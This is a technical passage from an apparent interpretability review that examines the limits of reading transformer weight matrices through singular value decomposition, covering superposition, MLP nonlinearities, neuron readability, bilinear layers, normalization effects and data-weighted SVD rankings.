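Even if language models use superposition, their features may not be arranged as neatly as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly specific to their model. Borobia and colleagues calculated how much the directions in 40 published matrices (24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from MLPs) interfere with each other under the best linear readout. Random directions came within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum, while the published matrices were 0.6% to 20% above it. Exact ties between singular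 values are therefore unlikely in practice, but the limit set by the rank applies to any arrangement.

### A network that seemed to compute in superposition

Storing features in superposition is different from computing with them. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious solution gives each neuron one input and ignores the other 50 inputs. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. They called this "compressed computation" because they weren't sure it was the same as computation in superposition.

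Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network embeds its inputs as 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, using a fixed matrix W_E, and reads them back with W_Eᵀ. These directions are not quite perpendicular, so the stream returns W_EᵀW_E x instead of x. To reach the target, the MLP has to produce

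ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

The second term is a linear mixture of the inputs. Without it, the trained network did no better than the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixture also lost its advantage when the researchers then fine-tuned it on clean targets. For small M, the loss fell as M grew.

The neurons' read and write directions lay mostly in the subspace spanned by the top 50 singular vectors of the training target, I + M. The SVD of the target therefore located the right subspace but did not explain the individual neurons, and Bhagat and colleagues leave the full mechanism open. Their finding also casts doubt on one test by Braun and colleagues, who assumed that this network's true mechanisms were 100 separate functions.

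Computation in superposition can still arise in training. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which also removed the unintended mixture. With the usual squared error, the network computed only half of the functions. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the output switched to the second input in every pair they tried. The obvious solution had 28 times the loss of this network. Every exponent they tried above 2 gave a similar result, so in this task the choice of loss determined whether superposition appeared. Language models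 train on yet another loss, and it is unclear which case they resemble.

### What less superposition would mean for the SVD

The rank limit would still matter, though less often, if superposition turned out to be rare. Superposition means there are more features than the residual stream has dimensions, whereas the SVD's limit is the rank of one matrix. A head in GPT-2 has rank 64 and reads from a stream of at least 768 dimensions, so it could take part in more than 64 mechanisms even if every feature in the stream had its own perpendicular direction.

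Equal singular values could also remain a problem. In the squared-error network above, 50 neurons each handle one input, without superposition. If their input weights are all the same size, the 50 nonzero singular values of W_in are equal, and the SVD can return any rotation of the 50 features. Examining the neurons one by one would identify the features immediately. So when an MLP has less superposition, reading single neurons might work better than reading singular vectors.

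The SVD could be more useful for OV and QK matrices, which have no neurons at their input or output. Even there, it would recover the features only if they were nearly perpendicular and unequal in strength. Having enough dimensions guarantees neither, although training does push features toward right angles in some small attention heads.

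## MLP layers, where a nonlinearity separates two matrices

In a transformer's MLP, a nonlinearity sits between two matrices, W_in and W_out, so W_out doesn't act directly on the output of W_in. A network with one input number and two neurons shows the problem. Let W_in = (1, −1)ᵀ and W_out = (1, 1), with a ReLU between them. An input x gives the hidden values (x, −x), the ReLU sets the negative one to zero, and W_out adds the results to give |x|.

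Each matrix has a single nonzero singular value, √2. W_in writes along (1, −1)/√2 in the hidden space, and W_out reads along (1, 1)/√2. These directions are perpendicular, so W_out W_in = 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who looked only at the singular vectors would conclude that the network always outputs zero.

The identity ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 explains the mistake. After the ReLU, the hidden values are

½(x, −x) + ½|x|(1, 1)

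The first part is half of what W_in wrote, and W_out cancels it. The ReLU created the second part, which lies exactly along the direction W_out reads. The same split works for any ReLU layer without biases:

W_out ReLU(W_in x) = ½ W_out W_in x + ½ W_out |W_in x|

where the absolute value applies to each neuron separately. One can take the SVD of the product W_out W_in, but it describes only the first term. If x and −x are equally likely, that term is the best linear approximation to the layer. For the two-neuron network, the best linear approximation is zero.

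### Rotating the hidden space

Replacing W_in with QW_in, where Q is a rotation of the hidden space, keeps the singular values and right singular vectors the same, because (QW_in)ᵀ(QW_in) = W_inᵀW_in. The left singular vectors change from uᵢ to Quᵢ. In a linear network, replacing W_out with W_out Qᵀ would undo this change, but a ReLU between the two matrices prevents that. The table shows what happens to the two-neuron network when Q is a rotation by 45 degrees.

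| Network | W_in | W_out | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1)ᵀ | (1, 1) | \|x\| |
| W_in rotated | (√2, 0)ᵀ | (1, 1) | √2 ReLU(x) |
| Both rotated | (√2, 0)ᵀ | (0, √2) | 0 |

Every matrix in the table has the singular value √2, and the singular vectors on the network's input and output sides are the same in all three rows. Millidge and Black's word lists for MLPs used only the vectors on those sides, so rotating the hidden neurons in a GPT-2 MLP layer would change what the layer computes without changing any of the lists.

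The rotation matters because the ReLU acts on each hidden coordinate separately. This makes the axes of the hidden space, each of which is a neuron, special in a way that the residual stream's axes are not. The SVD does not use these axes. It finds perpendicular directions in the hidden space, and rotating the space would rotate those directions with it.

Rescaling can still change the SVDs of a ReLU layer's weight matrices without changing the layer's behavior, as it can for word embeddings. The rescaling multiplies a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divides its output weights by the same number. This preserves behavior exactly for ReLU but only roughly for GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that GPT-2 uses.

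The layer does have an exact decomposition that respects the nonlinearity. If wⱼ is row j of W_in and oⱼ is column j of W_out, then, leaving out biases,

MLP(x) = Σ f(wⱼ·x) oⱼ

with one term per neuron. The number of terms can exceed the rank of either matrix. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so each MLP matrix has at most 768 singular vectors on the stream's side. All of them are in use: *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) plots the 100 smallest singular values of both matrices in all 12 layers, and nearly all are well above zero. The spectrum therefore offers no obvious place to stop.

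### Whether single neurons are readable

An exact sum over neurons helps only if people can understand the neurons. For several years, most researchers thought this was impossible because many neurons responded to unrelated inputs. Two 2023 studies supported this view. In a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, and an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

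Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, recalls both figures and reaches a much more optimistic view. Its main number comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Like most current models, Qwen has gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, p and q, and computes

SiLU(p·x)(q·x)

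SiLU is another smoothed ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so a neuron can add its output vector to the stream or subtract it. Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

In Cammarata's account, most neurons that seem to mix topics started with one topic and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first described superposition, with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

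Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on judgments about how many weak activations to count and what qualifies as a single role. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a stricter rater might call separate topics.

The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests some of this by intervening on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts that were most active and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. Given these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though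 this is a fairly easy contrast. In a harder test, the second model simulated a neuron's activations token by token from its description, and this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The simulation covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

The 7.8% may make the model look sparser than it is, because Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which is always on, untouched (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). Including it raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%, or to 12% if one ranks all the neurons together and allows the same rise in loss. inneratom-ai then applied that loss limit to 23 open models. Within each family of models without experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from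 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Fully explaining one prediction of the largest model could therefore mean accounting for hundreds of thousands of neurons, however readable each one is.

The router may also explain some of this selectivity. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons responded to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token it is. The study also doesn't address Cammarata's 90%, because checking that figure would take a separate labeling experiment.

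### What neurons write

Most early work on neurons examined which inputs activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead examined what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. An automated description based on the activating text did not mention the name.

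The same neuron shows how a nonlinearity can fix a sign that the SVD leaves open. Its gate is open only when the other factor is negative, so in practice the neuron subtracts its output vector and never adds more than a small amount of it. A list of the words that the vector promotes would therefore show what the neuron suppresses. The weights of W_out alone don't show whether the model adds or subtracts a given singular vector of that matrix.

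Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still serve different functions in different texts. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This seems to conflict with Manvi and Tajreen's result for Gemma-2-2B, where word lists hardly predicted the effects of early MLP directions. Both results could be right, because a direction may have a consistent effect on the model that its raw unembedding scores don't capture.

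Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented related concepts. So a single neuron is often only part of the mechanism behind a fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers selected neurons based on their descriptions and output words. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

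In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a set of features as the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. They also used neurons to trace the circuits behind particular outputs.

These studies cover open models and mostly ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts the Goodfire results but doubts that anyone can yet tell whether they apply to the leading labs' unpublished architectures. The author also notes that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron's usual activations may not reveal such behavior.

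### Detector-effector units

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* argues that singular vectors are the natural parts of an MLP. It defines a detector-effector unit as one rank-one term of a weight matrix's SVD, where the right singular vector is the detector and the left singular vector is the effector.

Each unit belongs to one matrix, so it stays on one side of the nonlinearity. The neuron activations are h = f(W_in x), and a unit of W_out contributes σᵢ(vᵢ·h)uᵢ. Its effector uᵢ lies in the residual stream, where we can translate it into words, but its detector vᵢ reads the neurons after f has acted, so the texts it responds to also depend on W_in and f. A unit of W_in has its detector in the residual stream, but its effector is a pattern across thousands of neurons, and f acts on the sum of all such patterns. Each unit is an exact component of its own matrix, but none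 connects a direction in the layer's input to a direction in its output.

Xue and Andrzejak report that, across the GPT-2 family, their causal scores for these units identify the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model, such as a sparse autoencoder.

The speed is a clear advantage. Fidelity to the weights, the other advantage they name, doesn't favor the SVD over neurons. Before the final normalization, the layer directly adds w_t·W_out h to the logit of token t. One can divide this amount among SVD units or among neurons:

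w_t·W_out h = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·h)(w_t·uᵢ) = Σ hⱼ(w_t·oⱼ)

Both sums are exact, but they would also be exact for rotated axes. A large score shows that a unit was active and that its output favored the predicted token. Evidence that the layer is built from such units would be that far fewer units than neurons are needed to account for most of a typical prediction, and that ablating the remaining units does little harm.

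In the two-neuron network, W_out has only one SVD unit, which reads (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and accounts for the entire output on every input, so its score would be perfect. But the output comes from the first neuron when x is positive and from the second when x is negative. At x = 3, deleting the second neuron changes nothing, while deleting the SVD unit reduces the output from 3 to 0. Under the ablation test, the network has two mechanisms that the SVD merges into one.

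Merging neurons can be useful. If many neurons write in similar directions, as might happen when a fact is spread across them, the leading left singular vectors of W_out would tend to capture what those directions have in common. Someone who cares more about what a layer can write than about when it writes it might prefer this summary to a list of neurons.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) gives a related reason for using singular directions. Most circuit-tracing studies treat a whole attention head or MLP as one unit, which hides separate functions inside it. Singular directions would improve on this because they are finer units. But an MLP can already be divided into neurons, so the argument is stronger for attention heads.

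For a ReLU layer, one can take an SVD across the nonlinearity by fixing the input. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The layer then acts on that input as the single matrix W_out D W_in. In the two-neuron network, this matrix is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The SVD of W_out D W_in is exact for all inputs with the same active neurons, but a large MLP has a vast number of possible combinations of active neurons. The method also needs data, as do the learned decompositions that train their components through the nonlinearity.

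### Bilinear layers

Another way around the problem is to change the layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a gated MLP and remove the nonlinearity from its gate, leaving

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. An output matrix then maps g(x) back to the stream. The layer still isn't linear, because it multiplies pairs of inputs, but its weights now allow an exact analysis.

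Let pⱼ and qⱼ be row j of W and row j of V, written as columns. Neuron j computes

(pⱼ·x)(qⱼ·x) = xᵀ(pⱼqⱼᵀ)x

To study the layer's output along some direction c, such as the direction that raises the score of one class, weight each neuron by how much it writes along c. If oⱼ is the neuron's output vector, the result is

xᵀBx, where B = Σ (c·oⱼ) pⱼqⱼᵀ

So the output along c is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, (B + Bᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (B − Bᵀ)/2. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing, because xᵀAx equals its own negative when Aᵀ = −A. Call the symmetric part S. It has perpendicular unit eigenvectors eᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and therefore

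xᵀBx = xᵀSx = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no interaction terms between them. Biases fit in as well, if one appends a constant 1 to the input.

This removes two of the difficulties with ordinary MLPs. First, flipping the sign of eᵢ makes no difference, because its activation is squared, and the eigenvalue determines whether it raises or lowers the output. Second, two layers with different neurons but the same output along c have the same S, and therefore the same eigenvectors, because a quadratic function has only one symmetric matrix.

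Being exact doesn't make the eigenvectors mechanisms, however. Suppose one neuron multiplies two features, x₁x₂, to detect when both are present. S then has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, with eigenvalues ½ and −½ and eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The decomposition rewrites the product as

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The eigenvectors are again the sum and difference of two features. This decomposition is correct, but the single neuron is easier to understand. When only x₁ is present, the correct output is zero, which requires the two eigenvector terms to cancel.

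In practice, the eigenvectors were often easy to recognize. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer to classify images, and decomposed the output for each class. For the handwritten digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues detected the digit's top stroke at different heights, and the next two detected its bottom curve. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues detected features of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. On pictures of clothing, the eigenvectors responded to particular edges, like the gap between trouser legs.

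Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by as little as 0.01%. Across retrained networks of the same size, the top eigenvectors for a given digit had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. But the patterns depended on the training method. Without regularization, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels at the edges, and adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. The top four positive eigenvalues for the digit 5 also lie close together, between about 0.10 and 0.14, so small changes to the weights could mix their eigenvectors.

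Pearce and colleagues tried their method on a task whose answer was already known. It came from a public interpretability challenge to work out how a network labeled images of digits. The label was "true" for images similar to one particular picture of a 1 or to its negative, and "false" otherwise. They trained a bilinear network on this task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was the hidden picture. A single eigenvector is enough because the input's dot product with it is squared, which gives the same result for a picture and its negative. This analysis used only the weights, while the earlier solution to the challenge required the original dataset and a hint about what to look for. But the method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which isn't bilinear.

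For language models, one first has to choose the output directions, because a layer in the middle of a transformer has no ready list of them, as a classifier does with its classes. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders trained on the layer's inputs and outputs. In a small language model, they found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not", and for many output features a few eigenvectors gave a good approximation. Without a list of features, one can flatten all the quadratic forms into a single matrix and get output directions from its SVD, but these directions must be perpendicular, and those with nearly equal singular values can be mixed together.

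Bilinear layers do better than ordinary ReLU MLPs at language modeling and appear to do nearly as well as the gated MLPs in current models. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers matched the gated MLPs' loss for the same training time and had a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. However, the exact analysis covers only one layer at a time, because feeding one bilinear layer into another produces products of four inputs, which a matrix of pairwise interactions cannot describe.

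## Large singular values that barely affect the output: normalization and the input distribution

The matrices in attention heads and MLPs don't act on the residual stream itself, because transformers normalize each token's vector before a layer reads it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which turns a vector x into

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/s + β

Here μ is the mean of x's coordinates, s is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned vectors of gains and biases. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. The SVD of the next matrix, W, doesn't account for any of these steps or for how strongly real text activates each direction, so a direction with a large singular value may contribute almost nothing to the output.

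### Folding the gains into the matrix

The gains γ multiply each coordinate by a fixed number, so the matrix that acts on the normalized vector is W·diag(γ). If W = diag(3, 1) and γ = (0.1, 1), the top singular direction of W is the first coordinate, with a singular value of 3, but the effective matrix is diag(0.3, 1), whose top direction is the second coordinate. A network with gains of 1 and the matrix diag(0.3, 1) would behave identically, so the SVD of the raw W partly reflects how training happened to split the product between W and γ.

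The normalization bias β adds the constant Wβ to the output, which one can merge into the layer's own bias. Subtracting the mean removes the part of x along the all-ones direction. The effective matrix then never receives input along that direction, even if that direction corresponds to its largest singular value, so one can remove the corresponding part of the matrix too. In an attention head, the gains enter the QK matrix on both sides, as diag(γ)W_QᵀW_K diag(γ), and the OV matrix only on the input side. The documentation for *transformer_lens.weight_processing*, a module in the interpretability library TransformerLens, lists gain folding and weight centering among its standard preparations.

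Folding removes the arbitrary split between W and γ. It can't absorb the division by s, which differs from token to token.

### Dividing by everything else in the stream

Suppose a token's stream has a component of 1 along some direction v, and the rest of the stream, perpendicular to v, has length 1. The total length is √2. If other layers increase the rest to length 7, the total becomes √50, and the component along v after normalization is five times smaller than before, even though neither its unnormalized value nor the matrix applied to it has changed.

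Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from treating the final LayerNorm's divisor as fixed in GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, normalized again and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. The usual estimate, which keeps the divisor fixed, differed from this true effect by 49% of the effect's size on average (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). Reading a singular vector through the unembedding relies on the same approximation.

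They also replaced the divisors in GPT-2 with constants, one at a time, while fine-tuning the model to adjust. The estimate was exact in the resulting model because the path to the logits was now linear. The loss on a filtered text collection rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 across the four sizes of GPT-2. So GPT-2 can learn to do without the division, but the original models do use it, and they divide by different amounts for different tokens. In GPT-2 medium, the stream of a text's first token grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of other tokens, so adding a vector of a given size to that stream has much less effect than adding it to another token's stream.

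The division also lets directions with near-zero singular values change the output. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) took the SVD of GPT-2 small's unembedding, with the gains folded in. Roughly the last dozen of its 768 singular values are close to zero, so anything written along those directions barely affects the logits directly. Yet a few neurons in the last MLP have unusually large output weights and write almost exclusively along those directions.

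These neurons work by lengthening the stream. If the stream has length 3 and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4, the total length becomes 5. After normalization, the stream's component along every other direction is 0.6 times what it was, and all the logits shrink by the same factor if we ignore the bias. This makes the model less confident but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. For example, if there are two candidate tokens whose logits differ by 4, the probability of the likelier one falls from 98% to 92%.

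To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, with and without holding the divisor fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six of the unusual neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, in some cases nearly all. They found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that ablating the three strongest such neurons increased the loss in the original model but had no effect once the divisors were constant. Their accompanying post, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports a much smaller effect in the largest GPT-2 models, possibly because the near-zero subspace is less clearly defined there.

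The SVD was useful here because it located the subspace these neurons write to. That subspace matters even though its singular values are small. The individual singular vectors within it probably mean little, because their singular values are all nearly equal.

### Weighting directions by the inputs

From here on, let x be the vector that W actually receives, with mean zero and covariance C. Because the left singular vectors are perpendicular, the squared length of the output is

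‖Wx‖² = Σ σᵢ²(vᵢ·x)²

with no cross terms. Averaging over inputs gives

E‖Wx‖² = Σ σᵢ² vᵢᵀCvᵢ

where vᵢᵀCvᵢ is the variance of the inputs along vᵢ. Suppose the singular values are 10 and 1, and the variances along their right singular vectors are 0.0001 and 1. The direction with singular value 10 contributes 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the average, and the direction with singular value 1 contributes 1. The direction that W stretches ten times less accounts for 100 times as much of the output.

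One could keep the singular vectors and rank them by σᵢ²vᵢᵀCvᵢ. But the readings vᵢ·x are generally correlated, so removing one term and keeping another may not be the best way to preserve the output. The data-aware alternative is to take the SVD of W·C^(1/2):

WC^(1/2) = Σ sᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ

If C has an inverse, then

Wx = Σ sᵢ(bᵢᵀC^(−1/2)x)aᵢ

The quantities in parentheses are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so sᵢ² is the average squared output along aᵢ. The aᵢ are the principal components of the output, and keeping the first k terms gives the best rank-k approximation on these inputs. If every vᵢ is an eigenvector of C, the data-aware terms are the ordinary SVD terms in a different order.

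The vectors that read the input, C^(−1/2)bᵢ, are usually no longer perpendicular, as *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) points out for one compression method. They can also differ from the typical inputs that activate each term, C^(1/2)bᵢ, whereas in the ordinary SVD the same vector plays both roles. In the earlier example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) writes (3, 4) for a cat and (0, 5) for a car. If the two are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.04 and 1, the top output direction is within about 1° of what a car writes. The vector that reads for it is about (0.80, 0.99), still close to cat + car, because a cat also writes 4 units in that direction. But the typical input that activates the term is about (0.03, 0.99), which is almost exactly a car.

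If cats and cars have equal variance, the weighted SVD returns the same mixtures as the plain one. Weighting by the data corrects for how much each direction varies, but the output directions must still be perpendicular, and the number of terms still can't exceed the matrix's rank.

Research on compressing language models shows that the plain ranking can be badly wrong. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) runs sample text through a model, collects the inputs to each matrix as the columns of X, and takes the SVD of WS, where SSᵀ = XXᵀ. S corresponds to C^(1/2), except that X isn't centered. The paper proves that dropping one term then causes an output error on the sample equal to that term's singular value. It compares this with an earlier method that only rescales each input coordinate. In one of its small examples of the earlier method, dropping the term with singular value 0.1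 causes an error of 1.1, while dropping the one with 0.9 causes an error of 0.7.

They then reduced the number of parameters in LLaMA-7B by 20%. For a square matrix stored as two factors, this means keeping only 40% of the terms. Compression raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on Wikipedia text from 5.68 to 20,061 with the plain SVD and to 7.94 with the weighted one. The sample text came from the same dataset, but the contrast was also large on web text, at 18,800 against 15.84. Plain truncation did far less harm in larger models, with a perplexity of 11.27 in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, so the 7B result doesn't show how large the mismatch is in general. Preserving a matrix's output also doesn't mean that each retained term is a separate mechanism.

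### What the softmax cancels

In a QK matrix, a term can vary a great deal and still have no effect. Let x be the vector of the attending token (the query) and y₁, …, yₘ those of the tokens it might attend to (the keys). The i-th term adds σᵢ(uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·yⱼ) to the score of token j. If vᵢ·yⱼ is the same for every j, the term adds the same number k to every score, and the softmax cancels it:

exp(zⱼ + k)/Σ exp(zₗ + k) = exp(zⱼ)/Σ exp(zₗ)

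This holds however large σᵢ is, and k may differ from one attending token to the next.

LayerNorm's bias shows that the two sides of the matrix are not interchangeable. Write the query as x + β and a key as y + β, and let M be the QK matrix. The score is

xᵀMy + xᵀMβ + βᵀMy + βᵀMβ

The softmax removes the second and fourth terms because they don't depend on the key. The third term remains, and it adds an amount to each key's score that depends on the key but not on the query.

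Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, use this to rank the singular directions of QK matrices. They run sample inputs through the model, measure how much uᵢ·x and vᵢ·y vary across the tokens of each input, and score each term as

σᵢ √(Var(uᵢ·x) · Var(vᵢ·y))

They tested this score against ranking by singular value alone. For each ranking, they removed the lowest-ranked terms until a set share of that ranking's total score was gone, without retraining the model. They ran the test on RoBERTa, a language model that answered questions about news articles (the NewsQA dataset), and ViT-B, an image classifier. They measured RoBERTa's performance with F1, which reflects the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

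| Model and layers | Share removed | Unmodified model | Ranked by singular value | Ranked by SVD-Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, layers 4–7 (F1) | 30% | 70.81 | 20.73 | 59.77 |
| ViT-B, layers 6–8 (accuracy, %) | 10% | 81.08 | 77.84 | 77.94 |
| ViT-B, layers 6–8 (accuracy, %) | 20% | 81.08 | 77.13 | 77.62 |
| ViT-B, layers 6–8 (accuracy, %) | 30% | 81.08 | 76.12 | 76.86 |

Singular values were badly misleading on RoBERTa, where ranking by them did much worse than ranking with data, even though it kept about ten more terms per head. On ViT-B, using data improved accuracy by less than one point, so singular values alone were nearly sufficient. Both rankings used the same singular vectors, so the test supports weighting those vectors by data but gives no reason to prefer them to other axes.

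The method needed little data. When RoBERTa answered questions about Wikipedia articles instead, F1 after truncating layers 8–11 varied by only 0.25 points as the sample grew from 100 to 19,548 examples. Removing more than half of each head's 64 terms lowered F1 by 0.16 points in those layers, but by about 31 points in layers 4–7. Sanyal and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-2-7B, but that model uses rotary position embeddings, so a single QK matrix doesn't fully describe its attention scores.

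However, SVD-Attention's score for a term is zero whenever the queries' components along uᵢ or the keys' components along vᵢ are constant, and only constant key components guarantee that the term has no effect. Suppose every query has the same component along uᵢ, and two keys have components 0 and 1 along vᵢ. If σᵢ(uᵢ·x) = 2 and the other terms score the keys equally, the second key gets 88% of the head's attention, compared with 50% without this term. SVD-Attention still gives the term a score of zero because the queries don't vary along uᵢ.

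Such fixed preferences may well be common. In the original GPT-2 model that Baroni and colleagues examined, 55% of heads gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token of the text. They don't report which QK terms produce this pattern, but a nearly constant query component combined with a distinctive first token could do so. A score can allow for this by using the mean square of uᵢ·x in place of its variance, while keeping the variance on the key side:

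σᵢ √(E[(uᵢ·x)²] · Var(vᵢ·y))

For a given query, the variance of the term across the keys is σᵢ²(uᵢ·x)² Var(vᵢ·y), so this version measures how much the term separates the keys. It agrees with the original score when the queries average zero along uᵢ. It still scores each term separately, so it misses how terms with correlated readings can reinforce or cancel each other.

### The lower end of the spectrum

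Training can also leave small singular values on directions that contribute heavily to the output. Suppose the inputs have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, with singular values of 0.2 and 1. The first direction contributes 0.2² × 100 = 4 to the average squared output, and the second contributes 1. A network might learn such a small singular value because it has to scale down a very strong input without discarding it.

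*Small Singular Values Matter* found singular values below the range that random matrix theory predicts in BERT, Pythia and Llama, and some of them may belong to directions like this. For BERT's W_in, which maps 768 dimensions to 3,072 neurons, the theory predicts that the largest singular value before training is about three times the smallest, so training can push values below the random range as well as above it. In block 10, W_in has outliers both below and above that range.

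The study then compares each right singular vector with the eigenvectors of C and records the highest cosine. For the outliers at both ends of the spectrum of BERT's W_in, this cosine exceeds 0.5, whereas random directions in 768 dimensions would reach about 0.1. The overlap is much lower in the middle of the spectrum. W_O in the same block of Pythia has no outliers and no notable overlap. In Pythia's MLPs, the overlap at the top of the spectrum appears within the first 1,000 training steps, but the overlap at the bottom develops mostly late in training.

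These overlaps suggest that training fits singular vectors to the data at both ends, though only loosely. The measure also uses the closest eigenvector regardless of its variance, so it doesn't show that a weak singular direction receives strong inputs. Removing directions is a more direct test.

The researchers took one type of matrix at a time, divided its singular values into ten equal groups by rank, and set one group to zero in every layer of Pythia. Removing the largest tenth always did the most damage. In the query, key and value matrices, removing lower-ranked groups generally did less damage. In both MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth increased perplexity more than removing a group from the middle. The final version, published at NeurIPS in 2025, likewise reports that removing the outliers does far more harm than removing values within the random range.

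Ranking by singular value therefore correctly identified the most important group but misordered some of the others. Each group contains many directions from many layers, so the experiment can't show that any one direction is a mechanism.

*Small Singular Values Matter* also addresses a disagreement about whether small singular values are important. Hsu and colleagues found them important when compressing fine-tuned models, while Sharma and colleagues improved some models by removing them without further fine-tuning. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning on yes/no questions barely changed the final accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. After fine-tuning, this tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups.

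The preprint concludes that small singular values become important only through fine-tuning. But a model that loses them before fine-tuning can compensate for the loss during fine-tuning, which could produce the same result. In Pythia's MLPs, the smallest singular values mattered even without fine-tuning on a task.

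## Rotations inside attention heads that change the weights but not the behavior

Training can split a product between LayerNorm's gains and the next matrix in many equivalent ways, and that matrix's SVD depends on the split. Attention heads have the same problem between queries and keys, and between values and outputs. As a result, the SVD of W_Q alone can change greatly without changing the head's behavior.

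### The free matrix between queries and keys

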